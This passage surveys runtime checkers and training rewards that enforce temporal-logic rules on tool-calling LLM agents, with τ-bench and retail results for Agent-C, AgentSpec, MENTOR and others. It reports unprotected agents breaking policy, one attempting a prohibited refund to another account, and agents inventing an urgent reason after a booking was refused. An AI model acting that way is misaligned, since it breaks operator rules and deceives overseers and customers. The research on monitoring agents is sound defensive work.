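A language-model agent works on a task by writing tool calls. Each call names a function, such as "refund", and gives its arguments, such as an order number. The surrounding software runs the function and adds the result to the text from which the language model continues. Suppose such an agent works in customer service. It may not issue a refund until it has identified the customer, and it may not send e-mail after it has read a confidential file:

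- refund: ¬refund W identified
- e-mail: G(read_confidential → G ¬send_email)

W is the weak "until". It suits the first rule because a conversation that ends with no identification and no refund breaks nothing. Each step is a single call, so reading and sending never coincide, and the second rule avoids the flaw in the clean-kitchen rule. The first rule lifts a prohibition and the second imposes one:

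| Customer identified | Confidential file read | Forbidden calls |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | refund |
| yes | no | none |
| no | yes | refund, e-mail |
| yes | yes | e-mail |

A filter that receives only the proposed call cannot enforce either rule. The call "refund order 17" is identical in the first and second rows, so the filter must either block it in both, which denies everyone a refund, or allow it in both, which gives refunds to strangers. The corridor example has the same problem, with moves instead of calls.

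According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the typical rules in use today inspect the pending call and at most one flag from earlier in the session. One flag per rule is enough when the agent handles a single customer, but not when it handles several, because identifying one customer must not give access to another's orders. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same problem for a travel agent that must check the distance of a trip before booking it, and may not book a flight if the distance is under 500 km. *MENTOR* tracks each route separately, because otherwise a check of Toronto–Chicago would permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal, and one short trip would rule out flights on every route.

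### Agent-C: checking a call against the record

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for rules of this kind. Its language has five main predicates. "Before" requires an earlier call, "After" requires a later one, and "Seq" requires two calls in a given order. "Forall" restricts every call to a tool, and "Exists" requires at least one. In a slightly simplified notation, the refund rule is

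Before(refund(order = o), True, f: find_user(email = e), output(f) = owner(o))

For every refund, there must be an earlier lookup whose result was the owner of that order. The "True" means that the rule applies to all refunds. The owner comes from the company's database, which a rule can consult as well as the history. The e-mail rule is a negated "Seq":

¬Seq(read(file = f), contains(f, "confidential"), send_email(to = a), True)

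Agent-C keeps a record of every call, including its arguments, result and the relevant database values just before it. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record, translates the record and the rules into first-order logic, and passes both to Z3, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true. Agent-C runs the call only if some continuation of the record would satisfy every rule.

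This check can look ahead. Suppose the agent must also eventually e-mail the customer a summary, a requirement the designer writes with "Exists". If the agent read the confidential file first, it could never send the summary, so Agent-C blocks it from reading the file until it has sent the e-mail. A check of the current avoid set would have missed this conflict, as it missed the school pad in the drone example.

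However, the check is weaker than the game used to compute a classical shield, because it requires only that some compliant continuation is possible. Suppose every refund must be followed by a letter, and a letter requires an earlier successful address lookup. Agent-C allows the refund first, since a successful lookup could still follow. If the lookup then fails, the agent cannot send the required letter. A shield computed against the worst possible results would require the lookup before the refund. Kamath and colleagues prove compliance for runs that end normally, and Agent-C marks a run that stops with an unmet obligation as an error.

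When Agent-C rejects a call and has access to the model's probabilities for each next word fragment, it discards the call and lets the model generate another from the same point, with a penalty on repeating the rejected one. Commercial providers don't expose all these probabilities, so with their models Agent-C has to prompt again with the whole text. In both cases, after a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message with possible reasons, which the model can take into account at the next step.

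Kamath and colleagues compared the two procedures on the small open model Qwen3-8B. Neither allowed a violation. Regenerating from the same point completed 42.1% of retail tasks, compared with 36.5% for repeated prompting, and produced about 40% less output.

### Violations and completed tasks

The main tests used 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. The table gives the percentage of runs with a violation, then the percentage in which the agent completed the task without one. DynaGuard is a language model that checks each tool call against the written policy, and AgentSpec is a rule-based system.

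| Model | Protection | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 62.3, 25.5 | 64.7, 17.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | DynaGuard | 22.9, 9.6 | 30.6, 17.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 15.9, 37.4 | 20.7, 38.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 0, 53.3 | 0, 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 7.0, 76.5 | 30.0, 42.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 0, 80.5 | 0, 43.5 |
| GPT-5 | none | 8.1, 71.0 | 28.7, 38.0 |
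| GPT-5 | Agent-C | 0, 73.6 | 0, 42.8 |

A system that refuses every call that would break a formula has no violations of that formula by design, so the zeros confirm that the software works, not that the formulas match the written policy. The completion rates are more informative. Protection can make agents less useful, as DynaGuard did on the retail tasks, but Agent-C raised the completion rate for every model in the table.

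The gains for the two stronger models, both from 2025, are small. Claude broke the airline policy in 30% of runs without protection, but preventing all of these violations raised its task completion rate by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of those runs must have failed in another way. With Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec completed slightly more airline tasks than Agent-C, although it allowed violations in a fifth of the runs.

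Kamath and colleagues added 17 tasks in each domain in which the customer pursues a forbidden goal. In the 17 retail tasks, Claude without Agent-C broke the policy in 13 and carried out the forbidden goal in five. With Agent-C, it did neither in any of them. In one task, the customer wanted a refund sent to an account other than the one used to pay. Without Agent-C, Claude attempted the refund even though its instructions prohibited it. With Agent-C, it refused and passed the case to a person. That rule depends on the database, not on the order of calls, so a filter with database access could also have enforced it.

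Checking slows agents down. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average under Agent-C and 333 seconds without protection. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives Agent-C's reported results less weight than AgentSpec's because the Agent-C paper was still a preprint, whereas AgentSpec had passed peer review.

### Rules that can refer to history, and rules that cannot

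*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses a simpler format, in which each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to ask the user for confirmation. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the language model re-examine its plan.

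This format has no temporal operators, but the check is an ordinary function that can receive the agent's whole trajectory. A designer can therefore write the refund rule with "refund" as the trigger, "no earlier successful lookup for this customer" as the check and "stop" as the enforcement. The designer's code, rather than the rule, then keeps track of earlier steps, much like the hand-written bit that could have replaced the automaton in the disappearing-obstacle test.

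Most of AgentSpec's own tests did not require memory of earlier steps. For example, one rule stops a household robot from pouring liquid onto any object not listed as safe to get wet, and checking this rule requires only the current action and object. With the rules in force, the robot carried out none of the hazardous instructions in ten categories, and its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

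Progent, another rule-based system, judges each call only by that call's arguments. It can take earlier steps into account only through a language model, which may rewrite the rules after each permitted call. Anand and colleagues tested it on office tasks in which an agent may install software only after checking its approval tier and scanning it for vulnerabilities. Across all runs in that domain, the same call changed from blocked to allowed only once, so the rewriting almost never lifted a prohibition.

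*Sapien* (2026) blocks calls by default, whereas Agent-C allows them. Sapien's policies describe the permitted sequences of calls, and a call goes through only if the history plus that call is the beginning of such a sequence. If a designer forgets a legitimate sequence, Sapien blocks too much and the agent gets stuck, so the mistake is easier to notice than a forgotten rule in Agent-C, which permits too much.

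Agents often get stuck even when the rules are right. In one flight-booking task, the customer wanted business class but lacked the required urgent reason. AgentSpec blocked the request in 13 of 20 runs, and five runs ended with no flight at all. The agent should have booked economy, but it was not told to. In an extreme case under DynaGuard, an agent made 50 blocked calls in a row.

MENTOR, the system by Anand and colleagues, addresses this by computing which calls make progress as well as which are forbidden. It compiles the formulas into a game between the agent and its environment, as in shielding, and adds goals such as "eventually a successful booking". When it blocks a call, it suggests a permitted one, such as the missing distance check or the same booking in economy class. It also prevents the agent from finishing while a goal is unmet, until the number of calls reaches a limit.

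A task counted as a success only if it passed the compliance test in all five runs. On 57 retail tasks, the small open model Gemma 4 succeeded on 16% without protection, 19–21% with AgentSpec, Progent or DynaGuard, and 40% with MENTOR. GPT-5.4 mini rose from 21% to 40%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rose only from 23% to 26%, which is within the margin of error. Blocking alone helped little here, which is unsurprising because an agent can satisfy a weak "until" by doing nothing.

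### Training on a compliance score

All these systems leave the language model unchanged, but *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses temporal-logic rules as a training reward. A program checks a finished run against a list of weighted rules, and the compliance score is the weight of the satisfied rules divided by the total weight. Some rules depend on earlier results. In one task, the agent receives a list of numbers and must use one tool for the even ones and another for the odd ones.

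Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on 300 examples. Half of the reward was the compliance score, a quarter was for the right answer, and a quarter for similarity to a reference solution.

| Test | Compliance before, after | Correct answers before, after |
|---|---|---|
| Two unseen task patterns | 0.63, 0.80 | 7.7%, 46.2% |
| Familiar patterns, unseen tool names | 0.65, 0.77 | 23.1%, 61.5% |
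| Full benchmark | 0.56, 0.78 | 13.4%, 57.2% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls also fell from 50.5 to 9.1. The improvement on unseen patterns suggests that the model learned something general about following procedures. But Elkoussy and Perez trained only one model, and the tools did only integer arithmetic and had names like "tool_a". The other two parts of the reward may also account for some of the gain.

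A score of 0.78 also means that the trained model still broke many rules. The reward has the familiar weakness of a penalty, since breaking a rule lowers it only by that rule's share of the weight. A correct answer adds 0.225 more to the reward than a wrong answer in the right format, which gets a tenth of the credit. Ignoring the similarity term, a rule would need 45% of the total weight before breaking it cancelled that gain, and no list can contain more than two such rules. For a rule like "no refund before identification", the score is therefore better suited to teaching the agent the procedure than to guaranteeing that the agent follows it.

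The same rules can block calls while the agent runs. Elkoussy and Perez tested this on seven untrained models. Each blocked call produced a warning, and the model could proceed by repeating the call. Average compliance rose for five models, in one case from 0.79 to 0.96, and fell slightly for the other two. Ending the run after three violations of the same rule was the worst of the three settings for four of the models, because they could no longer recover.

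### Exact labels for calls, uncertain labels for words

The automata and formulas used for robots apply almost unchanged to software agents, and the labels are often more accurate. Software can record exactly which function it ran and with which arguments, whereas a robot's camera can misidentify an object. Blocking a call also leaves the database unchanged while the agent chooses another action, but a drone moving too fast to stop can't pause to do the same. Elkoussy and Perez point out that blocking can still do harm halfway through a procedure if earlier calls have already changed something.

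The designer has to distinguish a tool call from its result. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) notes that the result is unavailable until the tool returns. If "identified" becomes true as soon as the agent calls the lookup, a failed lookup still lifts the ban on refunds. Agent-C's rule avoids this by requiring a particular output from an earlier call.

Much of what matters in customer service does not appear in the agent's tool calls, however. The retail policy requires the customer's consent to some actions, and customers give that consent in conversation. Kamath and colleagues gave the agent an extra tool that only records that the customer has agreed. The formula can then require this record, but the language model still decides whether "I suppose so" counts as agreement. The solver checks the order of the calls exactly but cannot check whether the customer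 really consented.

MENTOR uses a separate language model to turn the customer's request and any free-text results into labels. In the flight example, unprotected agents often invented an urgent reason after the booking tool had rejected business class. MENTOR accepts a reason only if the customer gave it in the original request, so the agent has no incentive to invent one. The labelling model must still recognise an urgent reason, however. In the tests, open models without fine-tuning did this poorly, while GPT-4.1 mini and a fine-tuned four-billion-parameter open model did it well enough. Sapien also uses a language-model classifier to evaluate conditions written in ordinary language.

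Text that the agent writes is even harder to check. The e-mail rule is meant to keep the file's contents inside the company, but its formula only forbids calling a function. Anand and colleagues state that MENTOR checks tool calls but cannot ensure that the agent's written answers are correct, and therefore isn't suitable where the agent has to converse with people.
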